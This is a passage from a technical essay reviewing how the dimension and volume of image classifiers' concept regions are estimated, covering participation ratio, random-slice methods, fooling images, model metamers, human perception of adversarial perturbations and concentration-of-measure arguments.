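Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived a more general rule. For P inputs, Q measured features and a true dimension γ,

1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

Chun and colleagues' rule reduces to the formula for static when there are N images, D pixel values and no limit on the true dimension. They also give a corrected estimator that removes most of the effect of sample size.

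The formula gives 3,063 for a million images of static at CIFAR-10 size and 130,834 for a million at ImageNet size. The table lists these values beside the reported ones. The 2NN figures for static are rough estimates based on the distribution of distances between random images.

| Region | Reported PR | PR of a million static images | Reported 2NN | 2NN of a million static images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
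| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | about 3,060 | 3,063 | at least 500 | about 460 |
| CLIP, 32 by 32, "cat" | 2,650 | 3,063 | at least 412 | about 460 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | over 130,000 | 130,834 | not measured | – |
| CLIP, 224 by 224 | over 135,000 | 130,834 | at least 3,450 | about 3,500 |

For the WideResNet and ResNet-50, the PR is almost exactly what static would give, and the 2NN values are close too. Static in which every pixel value is 0 or 1 would give a 2NN of about 500 at CIFAR-10 size, and Salvatore and colleagues found that their samples tended towards extreme values. Collecting more images would hardly help separate the two cases, since even a million times as many static images would raise their 2NN only to about 650.

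The participation ratio (PR) of over 135,000 for CLIP is higher than a million independent images should give on average, whatever region they come from. Reaching it would take about 1.3 million images, or an estimator that corrects for sample size. The difference matters little to the argument, because both this PR and the highest average expected from a million images are close to the full dimension.

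The low-resolution CLIP experiment is the only row in which the PR is clearly below the value for static, so the network did affect the samples there. The effect could be small, because a single direction with 23 times the variance of each of the others would be enough to lower the PR from 3,063 to about 2,650.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes similar distortions in measurements taken inside a language model. Noise that spreads evenly over all directions raises the PR towards the ambient dimension, while the uneven eigenvalues of a limited sample lower it. The researchers dealt with the noise by splitting their data into two halves and keeping only the variation that the halves shared. The static in the images from the 2026 preprint's searches is different because each image, including its static, is a real member of the region, so no one could simply subtract the static as measurement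 error.

### The effect of the starting point

Each search stops as soon as it enters the region, so the samples lie just inside the boundary. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.02 per cent of the radius, so a uniform sample would also consist almost entirely of points near the surface. The searches find only the parts of the boundary that face their starting points, which is a more serious bias.

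For standard networks, the searches end very close to where they began. The squared distance they travel falls towards zero as the PR approaches the full dimension, whereas the squared distance between two random static images is about 512. Images that have moved so little are still almost the same static, so their covariance matrix must be nearly that of static and their PR must be close to 3,063. The samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, with fine and coarse detail equally strong.

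The critic who objected that dimension does not measure volume also started the searches from images of one uniform colour instead of static, and obtained a PR of about 3 and a 2NN of about 13. The critic published code but few details of the test, though the PR is easy to explain. An image of a single colour has just three adjustable numbers, its levels of red, green and blue, and a collection of such images in random colours has a PR of exactly 3. If the searches again moved only a short way, the PR would stay near 3.

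The region can contain both a nearly flat set of images close to uniform colours and a vast set close to static. It is at least as large as the largest set inside it, so the static-like samples are better evidence of its extent than the near-uniform ones. Nothing in the test suggests that the region has three dimensions, and the critic does not believe that it does.

Unlike the size of a set, however, the PR can fall when images are added. A large enough collection of images of static has a PR of about 3,070. Replacing a tenth of them with images of random uniform colours lowers the PR to about 270, and replacing half lowers it to 12. All the pixels in a uniform image vary together, so uniform images vary in only three directions, and the squares in the formula weight those directions heavily. The PR therefore describes the mixture of images that a search happens to produce, and the region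 itself has a PR only once someone decides how to weight its members.

Starting the searches from photographs would probably give a third estimate of the region's number of dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues ran searches from photographs of other classes to measure distances, and found these slightly shorter than the distances from static. Images that differ so little from photographs should have almost the same covariance matrix as the photographs, so for a standard network, the "cat" region would seem to have about as few dimensions as natural images have.

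These results fit the reading that Salvatore and colleagues prefer, in which the region passes close to nearly every static image, since otherwise the searches could not have ended so near their starting points. They also fit the critic's complaint that the estimate gets its dimensions from the starting images. Both are true for standard networks, because a search that moves only a short way shows that the region is close and also keeps the variation of its starting point. The high PR is therefore mostly a consequence of the short distances rather than separate evidence.

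The starting points do not determine the result for every network. In the most robust networks, searches that start from the same kind of static move much further and end with an average PR of about 250. A search that moves this far can lose most of its original variation, so the PR in those networks reflects more of the region's shape.

Random walks that stay inside the region could show how much the starting point matters. One walk would start at an image close to static and another at an image close to a uniform colour. Each would reject any step that takes the confidence below the threshold. If both walks eventually gave the same PR, that PR would describe the region with all its members weighted equally. If they gave different PRs, the walks might be stuck in separate parts of the region or need much longer to spread out.

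### Random slices through the input space

Four years earlier, Fort and colleagues estimated the dimension of concept regions by cutting the input space with random flat slices and looking for the lowest-dimensional slice that still hit the region. Their method does not use the covariance of samples.

The method relies on the fact that random flat shapes of dimensions a and b almost certainly meet in a space of D dimensions if a + b is at least D, and almost certainly miss each other otherwise. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line and a random plane almost certainly meet, since 1 + 2 equals 3, while two random lines almost certainly miss, since 1 + 1 is less than 3. So if a is the smallest dimension at which random slices hit an unknown flat shape, the shape's dimension must be D − a.

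To apply this to a network, the researchers took a photograph X₀ that did not belong to the target class and chose d random perpendicular directions. The slice consists of all the images

X = X₀ + θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θ_d v_d,

where v₁ to v_d are the random directions and θ₁ to θ_d say how far to go along each. An optimiser adjusted only these d numbers, starting from zero, to make the probability of the target class as high as possible. The researchers did this ten times for each value of d, with a new photograph and new directions each time, and fitted a curve to the probabilities reached. The value of d at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the cutting-plane dimension, and subtracting it from 3,072 gives the estimated dimension of the region.

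For a ResNet with more than 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, all ten class regions had more than 3,000 dimensions, out of 3,072 in the input space. Slices with fewer than 72 adjustable numbers were therefore enough to reach a probability of one half. By the same measure, the photographs in a single class had only about 4.5 dimensions. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, gave consistent results.

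The estimates also depend on what a network has learned. Regions were harder to hit, and so had a lower estimated dimension, in networks trained on shuffled labels unrelated to the pictures and in networks trained on only a few hundred images. The method therefore does not return a number near 3,072 for every network.

### What the slices measure

A concept region is not flat, so the rule about adding dimensions does not strictly apply to it. Fort and colleagues instead used Yehoram Gordon's 1988 theorem on the chance that a random slice misses a set. The theorem applies to sets on a sphere, so they first projected the region onto a sphere of radius 1 centred on the starting photograph. The projection preserves which directions from the photograph lead to the region but discards how far away the region is.

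The next step is to measure the size of the projected set S by its Gaussian width,

w(S) = average of [ max over x in S of g · x ],

where g is a list of D independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. In plain terms, it picks a random direction, finds how far the set reaches that way, and averages over many directions. The result is scaled so that a flat shape of n dimensions that passes through the photograph has a width of about √n. The squared width therefore agrees with the ordinary dimension for flat shapes, and Fort and colleagues use it as the effective dimension of any other shape. In *Random matrices acting on sets* (2025), the same quantity governs how much a random compression of data can distort the distances within a set.

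For a slice of dimension d, let k = D − d. Gordon's theorem says that if w is smaller than a number a_k, which is almost equal to √k, then

P(the slice misses) ≥ 1 − 3.5 × exp(−(a_k − w)²/18).

The slice will therefore almost always miss a region whose squared width is far below D − d, so if slices of dimension d regularly hit the region, its squared width cannot be far below D − d.

If half of the 72-dimensional slices hit the region, a_k is about 54.8 and, by the theorem's inequality, w is at least 48.9. The region's effective dimension is therefore at least about 2,400, compared with the 3,000 obtained by treating the region as flat. The true figure may well be higher, and 2,400 would still be a lower bound if the optimiser had missed some intersections. This bound is far above any effective dimension measured for photographs.

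This effective dimension depends on how large the region looks from the starting photograph. For a solid ball of radius r whose centre lies at a distance L, it is roughly

D × (r/L)².

A ball has all 3,072 dimensions, but its effective dimension is only 31 if its radius is a tenth of the distance from the photograph to its centre. To reach 3,000, the radius would have to be almost 99 per cent of that distance, so that the ball's surface nearly touches the photograph. The measure thus combines the region's size with its distance, and a high value means that the region covers a wide range of directions from the photograph.

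Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the starting point, and average over many. They also tried starting points from different distributions, found that the choice had no effect, and used training photographs. The critic's objection therefore applies much less to the slices than to the PR. Every image in a slice is a photograph plus a combination of at most a few dozen fixed random patterns. The estimate depends only on whether the optimiser succeeds, so the starting point cannot add thousands of dimensions to it.

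Two differences between the studies complicate the comparison. The 2022 method sets no limit on θ₁ to θ_d, so some of the intersections its optimiser finds may lie outside the cube of valid images, with pixel values below 0 or above 1. The searches in the 2026 preprint clip every step to stay inside the cube. The 2022 study also counts a probability of 0.5 as a success, while the 2026 preprint requires 0.9 on CIFAR-10.

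Unlike the PR, the slices can rule out a region of a million scattered points. The squared Gaussian width of a million points on a sphere is at most 2 × ln(1,000,000), or about 28, so a small slice would almost never hit such a set. To have a squared width of 2,400, the region must contain at least 10³⁰⁹ points on the sphere that are all more than 11 degrees apart as seen from the photograph. The 2022 results therefore support the claim that a network accepts an immense number of clearly different inputs, if inputs outside the valid range count.

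Slicing measurements do not show that the region has much volume. Thin parallel sheets can fill almost none of the cube, yet a random line will eventually cross one of them. Slicing would therefore give such sheets a dimension of about 3,071, the same as a region that fills half the space.

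## Which of these inputs humans would accept

Nearly all the images that Salvatore and colleagues examined from concept regions look like static to a person. Researchers had known for over a decade that networks confidently label such images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that a network would recognise, hoping people would too. Most of the results were static or abstract patterns, yet networks assigned many to familiar classes with 99.99 per cent confidence. The researchers called these fooling images.

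### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. For each class, it keeps the image that has received the highest confidence from the network so far. It then picks one of the kept images, alters it at random, and replaces the kept image in any class where the altered version scores higher. The search needs only the network's output, not its gradient.

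The researchers encoded the algorithm's images in two ways. A direct encoding stores separate numbers for each pixel and starts from random noise, so its images look like static. An indirect encoding stores a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce lines, symmetry and repeated shapes.

LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94 per cent, was easy to fool. With the direct encoding, the search took fewer than 50 generations to find static that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding had a median confidence of 21.59 per cent across the 1,000 classes and reached 99 per cent in only 45 of them. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11 per cent in 5,000 generations.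 When the researchers followed the gradient instead, they also found mostly unrecognisable images with a confidence of 99.99 per cent.

Random pixel changes rarely move an image into a region, even a large one nearby, so their poor result on AlexNet does not mean that the network's regions are small or far away.

Many of the patterned images contain features of the class the network assigns to them. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues write that a person who knows the label can often see why the network assigned it, but would not have thought of it unprompted.

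Later experiments tested how well people can guess these labels. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), people's choices reliably agreed with the machine's, even for images of static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found only weak agreement, which varied greatly between people and between images. Much of this agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, helped by the short list of possible answers. It dropped almost to chance when the researchers controlled for such factors. Even reliable agreement would not mean the images fall in the human region, since someone can guess that a machine will answer "starfish" without thinking the image shows a starfish.

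### Confidence about static

A network's high confidence does not require much evidence for the class. The last step of a classifier turns a score z_k for each class into a probability,

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)],

and only the differences between the scores matter. Suppose a ten-class network gives some static a score of −20 for "cat" and −30 for everything else. All the scores are very low, but the "cat" probability is 99.96 per cent. To reach the threshold of 0.9, "cat" needs a lead of only 4.4 over nine equally scored rivals.

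Nguyen and colleagues also blamed the way such networks divide the input space. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region it assigns to a class may be much larger than the region that class's training photographs occupy. An image far from any boundary can therefore get a confident label even if it is nothing like those photographs. This is an early version of the volume argument, though Nguyen and colleagues did not measure volume or dimension.

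For one common type of network, high confidence far from the data is a mathematical certainty. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units and linear steps cuts the input space into a finite number of flat-sided pieces, and within each piece every class score is a linear function of the pixel values. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The path eventually enters a last piece and stays there, so that

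z_k(αx) = α(w_k · x) + b_k,

where w_k and b_k are fixed. If one class has the largest slope w_k · x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α and its probability approaches 1. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved this result in 2019.

The theorem only partly explains static, because α cannot grow without limit in a cube where pixel values stop at 1. Static is also not especially far from photographs. The pixel values of CIFAR-10 photographs have a variance of roughly 0.06, so two unrelated photographs are about 19 apart, and a photograph and a static image are about 21 apart. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes them less certain about unfamiliar inputs, but it does not determine how confident a network will be about any particular image inside the cube.

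### Attempts to reject such images

One remedy is to add a class for images that show nothing. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their ImageNet network with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class, then bred new images against the retrained network. Median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The same remedy failed on handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of breeding and retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found new ones that the network labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

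Retraining succeeded on ImageNet, but the network also rejected some pictures that people would accept. The researchers gave it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people had bred images with the same indirect encoding, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the encoding rather than the absence of an object.

Requiring several networks to agree did not solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three ImageNet networks with different designs, and after 4,000 generations the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes. They suggested that a model that also estimates how probable the image is, p(x), might be harder to fool, because it could lower its confidence in improbable images. At the time, no model of that kind could handle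 images as large as ImageNet's.

CLIP allows a different kind of rejection, because an image can fail to match any description. Salvatore and colleagues chose a threshold far above the scores of ordinary static, which drop to about 0.17 for long and detailed descriptions. Yet their gradient searches changed static until it passed the threshold, and the results still looked like noise. A threshold can therefore reject nearly all the static that a system would meet by chance and still accept a region full of static that a search can find.

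### Images with matching activations

A gradient search for high confidence may produce especially odd members of a region. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested people on model metamers, which a network processes much more like a real photograph. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is the equivalent for a network, an image that produces nearly the same activations as a particular photograph at a chosen stage.

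The researchers started from static and adjusted it by gradient descent until the network's activations at the chosen stage matched those for the photograph. Information in these networks flows only forwards, so a match at one stage carries over to all later stages, including the output. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of photographs match each other, and the network gave it the same label. If the photograph lies well inside the "cat" region, a closely matched metamer lies there too.

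People then saw each image briefly, followed by a noise mask, and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what it showed, so guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. Twenty-two participants viewed metamers of five standard networks, and another 21 viewed metamers of five networks trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. For all ten networks, recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones. The participants' errors at those stages had no reliable pattern, so the images did not seem to look like some other object.

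The same thing happened with sound when twenty people listened to metamers of two speech-recognition networks and tried to identify the word in the middle of each clip, out of 793 possibilities. They did much worse on metamers from late stages, many of which sounded like noise. Late-stage metamers were equally unrecognisable for networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture.

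A short calculation shows why there must be so many of these images. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, worked it out for networks that process linked data points instead of pixels, but the algebra is the same. If an input has d numbers, and small changes to it can alter the activations in r independent directions, then the set of metamers around it has

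d − r

dimensions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations just before its final classification step, so r is at most 2,048. With d = 150,528, the metamers of a single photograph at that stage locally form a set of at least 148,480 dimensions. This figure does not depend on any sampling method, unlike the participation ratio (PR). It also doesn't say how far the set extends or what the images look like. Any system that condenses so many numbers into so few has sets of this kind, and human vision must have them too.

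People and networks evidently ignore different things. When Feather and colleagues showed the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50 to other networks, those networks generally failed to recognise them as well. Across all the networks and stages, the images that other networks recognised were also the ones that people recognised. Much of what people reject is therefore peculiar to a single network. Each person's vision may have similar peculiarities, but no one can test this by generating human metamers in the same way. The researchers think such peculiarities are probably avoidable, because some changes to a network greatly reduced them.

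Adversarial training made the metamers of image networks more recognisable to humans in every case, whereas training on random noise of the same size did not help. Metamers from late stages were still less recognisable than ordinary photographs, and with only 16 possible answers, people can score above chance even on badly distorted images.

However, more robust networks did not necessarily have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but people recognised far more of the metamers from the one that avoided distortion when it shrank the image internally. Feather and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the region of images that people cannot tell apart from a given photograph with the region that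 the network cannot. The network is robust if its region contains all of people's region, and its metamers are recognisable if people's region contains all of the network's. A network can meet either condition without the other, and only the second limits how many images its region contains that people would reject.

If each network has its own peculiarities, an image that satisfies several networks at once should reflect fewer of those peculiarities. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by switching between networks every few steps of the search for a metamer. For a group of four convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, late-stage metamers remained recognisable. Other networks labelled them correctly about 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with less than 20 per cent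 in most earlier experiments. A group of standard transformers, a newer design, produced no such improvement. Robust transformers produced images that looked natural, but other networks often mislabelled them.

About 25 networks judged these images, and no people did. Feather's results suggest that networks are a reasonable substitute for people here, but these networks may share peculiarities with the ones used to make the images.

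### The dimension of photographs and the human region

The experiments with metamers test which images people accept. To study the human side, Salvatore and colleagues instead estimated the dimension of photographs. Each CIFAR-10 class had a PR of about 10 and a two-nearest-neighbour dimension (2NN) of just over 20 (10 and 21 for cats, 11 and 23 for trucks). Photographs of scenes at 224 by 224 pixels had a PR of about 20 and a 2NN of about 45. These estimates stopped changing as the researchers added more photographs, so they should be much more reliable than the estimates for the networks' regions.

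These estimates are reliable for photographs, but people accept much more than photographs. The online critic of the preprint points out that a cat photograph with a little noise added is still a picture of a cat. Noise can change every pixel value independently, so the human region extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, it therefore has full dimension, as the network's region does.

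For images that humans would call cats, PR and 2NN can be close to the values reported for a standard network's "cat" region. If we add different faint noise to each of a million copies of one cat photograph, everyone would still call every copy a cat. The copies vary equally in all directions, so they have the same PR and about the same 2NN as a million images of pure static, however faint the noise is.

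The critic also tried surrounding the object with strong noise, and found that both estimates could easily reach about 250. Shrinking CIFAR-10 photographs to the central 16 by 16 pixels and filling the remaining three quarters of the image with static also gives a PR of about 250, if the shrunken photographs keep a variance of 0.06 per pixel value and a PR of 10. The most robust networks' regions have the same average PR, but this doesn't show that those networks accept what people accept. The gap between 20 and 3,060 doesn't support a conclusion either, because it compares clean photographs with altered static.

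Width separates the two regions better than dimension. Suppose people accept every image that differs from a given cat photograph by at most 2/255 in each pixel value. These images fill a box with sides of 4/255, whose volume is

(4/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵⁵⁴⁴.

The box has all 3,072 dimensions but practically no volume. Larger tolerances increase the volume enormously, as the table shows for one CIFAR-10-sized photograph. The figures don't account for the edges of the cube, which would make the larger boxes somewhat smaller.

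| Images counted as "cat" | Dimensions | Volume share |
|---|---|---|
| Every value within 2 levels of the photograph | 3,072 | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁵⁴⁴ |
| Every value within 16 levels | 3,072 | 10⁻²⁷⁶⁹ |
| Every value within 64 levels | 3,072 | 10⁻⁹²⁰ |
| Central 16 by 16 pixels within 16 levels of a small photograph, anything elsewhere | 3,072 | 10⁻⁶⁹² |

Some images in the larger sets would show something other than a cat, because a change of 64 levels is enough to draw a different object faintly. But these images are a minute fraction of the box, and nearly all of its volume consists of the photograph with random noise. The figures therefore depend on whether people can still see the cat through noise of that strength. In the last row, nearly all the images show a small cat surrounded by static. The typical member of the human region, by volume, probably looks nothing like a clean photograph either.

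The number of different cat photographs makes little difference to these totals. Twenty dimensions with ten distinguishable steps each would give 10²⁰ photographs, which would add only 20 to an exponent in the hundreds or thousands. If a network's "cat" region filled even a millionth of the input space, it would be larger than any of these estimates of the human region by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The conclusion that alien inputs exponentially outnumber familiar ones may therefore be right for standard networks. But it depends on the share of the input space that the network's region fills, which the preprint does not measure, and very little on the low dimension of photographs.

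Robustness further complicates the comparison of dimensions. Attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually allowed to change each pixel value by up to 8/255. If a network stayed confident under all such changes to every cat photograph, its cat region would contain a full-dimensional box around each photograph, as people's does. The region could therefore never have 20 dimensions in the strict sense, and close to photographs it would have to be wider than a vulnerable network's region.

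A fairer test would measure the human limits directly. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) begins to do this. Its system changes a photograph slightly, asks a participant to distinguish the result from the original, and uses each answer to set the size of the next change. It tests 18 directions of change, positive and negative, along three components at each of three stages of a robust ResNet-50. People were less sensitive to changes based on the early stage than to those based on the late stage, so the set of images they cannot distinguish from the original is wider in some directions than in others. Eighteen directions are a tiny sample of a space with 150,528 dimensions. People also still recognise a cat in many images that they can easily tell apart from the original, so the limits measured in this experiment lie well inside those of the human "cat" region.

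### Recognisable images from robust networks

Salvatore and colleagues also compared the contents of the regions with photographs. They show one image per class from each of four CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies of 0, 43, 60 and 71 per cent. None of the images from the two weaker networks is recognisable, although the 43 per cent network is already considerably robust. That network's regions have a PR between 1,397 and 3,016. The researchers single out five images from the two stronger networks as recognisable.

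| Robust accuracy | Class | PR of the region | 2NN in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | deer | 80 | 289 |
| 71% | dog | 133 | 2,138 |
| 71% | horse | 140 | 289 |
| 60% | horse | 289 | 2,183 |
| 60% | dog | 307 | 2,176 |

All five come from the lowest-dimensional regions of their networks, measured by PR. The researchers take this to suggest that a region must approach the dimension of photographs before its members look right to people. The lowest PR, 80, is still eight times that of photographs. On ImageNet, the images from robust networks contain textures, patches of consistent colour and parts of objects, while those from standard networks look like noise.

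Three of the 2NN values in the caption contradict this account. They are above 2,100, which would make these the highest-dimensional regions in the preprint by that measure, far above the 500 or so for a standard network. They are also hard to believe, because they are more than four times what pure static would give, and the text reports an average of about 150 for the most robust networks. A value of 2,138 for one class out of ten would alone put a network's average above 210. The values may be missing a decimal point, since 213.8, 217.6 and 218.3 would be consistent with the rest, but the caption gives them as whole numbers.

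Low PR and recognisable images may be linked for another reason. If a search on a robust network produces much the same dog every time, the images will be recognisable and vary little, which gives them a low PR. Both properties would then reflect where the search tends to end, and the region could still contain a great deal of static that the search does not reach. The researchers also selected the five images by their own judgement, without a test like Feather's in which people choose a label.

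Robust networks do much less well on a comparison of the main directions of variation. Salvatore and colleagues took the directions that account for 90 per cent of the variance among photographs of a class, and the same number of leading directions for the images from a network's region. They measured the angles between the two sets. The agreement was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. When they included more of the network's directions, the agreement rose about as fast as it would for random directions.

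The result for standard networks was almost inevitable. Their images vary about equally in every direction, so which directions count as leading depends largely on chance in the sample. The result for robust networks is more informative because their images vary more in some directions than in others. Those directions bear little relation to the ones in which photographs vary most, even where individual images look like animals.

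The researchers also compared how much of the images' contrast is in coarse and fine detail. In photographs, the power at a spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², so detail twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. The standard networks' images have a flat spectrum. The spectrum steepens as robust accuracy rises, but it never becomes as steep as that of photographs, and the images have more power overall than photographs do. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the excess partly to the search, which pushes pixel values towards their extremes, and partly to the many corners of the cube.

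These comparisons measure how closely an input resembles photographs, which is a stricter standard than whether people would accept it. A cat photograph surrounded by static would do badly on the frequency test, and probably on the test of directions, but people would still see the cat.

### Small perturbations and human judgement

The box around a photograph belongs to the human region only if people give the same answer for every image in it, including those with the changes that most mislead a network. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested such changes on people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). Participants made relatively few errors when asked only to classify 256 by 256 pixel images with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. This supports the second row of the table of volumes if the result carries over to smaller images.

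The perturbations did affect people slightly, however. In one experiment, 38 people saw pictures very briefly and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Perturbations of up to 32 levels towards the wrong class raised their error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with the same perturbations turned upside down. Perturbations that large may have hidden useful detail, so the researchers ran further experiments with weaker ones and no time limit.

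In the most telling of these experiments, 389 people compared two versions of the same photograph. The researchers had perturbed one version to make networks classify it as a cat, for example, and the other to make them classify it as a truck, though the photograph showed neither. Participants chose which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. With changes of at most two levels, they chose the version perturbed towards the named class 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The difference was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with stronger perturbations. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3 per cent of the time.

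The bias appeared with perturbations from both convolutional networks and transformers. When participants compared the two directly, they more often chose the transformer's, which followed the edges in the photograph more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle regularities in natural images. People give these regularities very little weight when the picture clearly shows something else, but in a standard network they can outweigh everything else in the image.

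## Why a large region would lie close to every image

Perturbations that barely influence people can move a photograph into the region of a wrong class. Salvatore and colleagues attribute this to the region's size, since no image can be far from a region that fills nearly all of the input space. At least for images drawn at random, this argument is much stronger in thousands of dimensions than in an ordinary room, where a region could fill half the space and still be several metres from the opposite wall.

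### Concentration of measure

Take all the CIFAR-10-sized images whose average pixel value is at most one half. They make up half of the cube. An image with an average of 0.5 + a can reach this darker half by lowering every pixel value by a, which moves it a distance of a√D. But the average of 3,072 random values hardly varies. Its standard deviation is 1/√(12D), or about 0.005. When we multiply the two, D cancels:

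typical distance = √D × 1/√(12D) = 1/√12 ≈ 0.29.

A random image therefore typically lies within about 0.29 of the dividing line, however many dimensions there are, and 99.97 per cent of all images lie within 1 of the darker half. By contrast, the typical distance between two random images is √(D/6), which is 22.6 for these images and grows with D.

The same holds for any other half of the cube, and mathematicians call the effect concentration of measure. If a set A fills at least half of the cube, then

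share of the cube farther than ε from A ≤ exp(−πε²).

At ε = 1 the right-hand side is 4.3 per cent, and at ε = 2 it is about three millionths.

No arrangement of the set can get round this, because of what mathematicians call an isoperimetric inequality. In the plane, if we add a border of fixed width to shapes of equal area, the disc gains the least. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain the version for random numbers that follow a bell curve, where the sets that gain least are those lying on one side of a flat boundary. Replacing each bell-curve number by its percentile turns it into an evenly spread number between 0 and 1 and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. This carries the result over to the cube, for regions of any volume. If a region has volume share v, then at least

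Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + √(2π) ε)

of the cube lies within ε of it, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

| Volume share of the region | Half of all images lie within | 99% of all images lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1/10 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 14.8 | 15.7 |

These distances are upper limits and apply in any number of dimensions. Even a region that fills only a millionth of the cube is close to most of it, so a region doesn't have to fill nearly the whole cube for its volume to imply closeness. However, a region can be close to every image without having much volume, as thin sheets are.

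The largest squared distance that the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows is

3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3.0,

a distance of about 1.74. By the formula above, a region with a volume share of 10⁻⁵ lies within 1.70 of at least half of the cube. That is short enough in total, but the shortest route into the region may change some pixel values by far more than 8/255. For example, the images whose first pixel value is above one half fill half of the cube. An image with a first value of 0.1 has to raise it by 0.4 to join them, and extra pixels elsewhere do not help.

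Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved a similar result for strings of n zeros and ones, where distance is the number of digits that differ. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), they show that if a classifier errs on a fixed share of all strings, an attacker typically needs to flip at most about √n digits to reach an error. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that is roughly 116 digits out of 10,000, or 1,160 out of a million, so the fraction that has to change falls as n grows.

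These results are all for inputs drawn evenly from the whole space. Ford and colleagues apply the Gaussian version to noisy copies of real photographs. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value of a photograph, and the network misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, that distance is 0.23, while the noise moves each copy about 5.5 from the original. The result holds however photographs are distributed, but it is about the noisy copies. The distance is the same for the clean photograph only if the boundary is flat.

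### Rare errors on concentric spheres

A set of errors can also lie close to nearly all of the data while being too rare for testing to find. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, in 500 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

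They then searched for errors deliberately, taking up to 1,000 gradient steps from each starting point. After every step they moved the point back onto its sphere, so the right answer never changed. The nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average for starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away errors can be. If the network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

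Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. The errors keep their distance best when they form a single cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator, so even a small cap has to reach most of the way there. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent puts the nearest error within about 0.10 on average, and a rate of one in ten million allows about 0.23. To double the distance from 0.10, the network would have to cut its error rate from 1 per cent to about two in a million.

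But high dimension did not make the errors inevitable. The researchers also trained a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients. It classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. When trained on a continuous supply of new points, the network learned such a boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, it learned 325 coefficients outside the range. The effects of these coefficients cancel out at a typical point, so the researchers estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ (a figure caption gives 394 wrong coefficients and 10⁻¹¹). But an attacker can choose a point where the effects don't cancel. Dimension still mattered, because the attack found no errors in the original type of network with fewer than 100 dimensions.

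### A bound for every classifier

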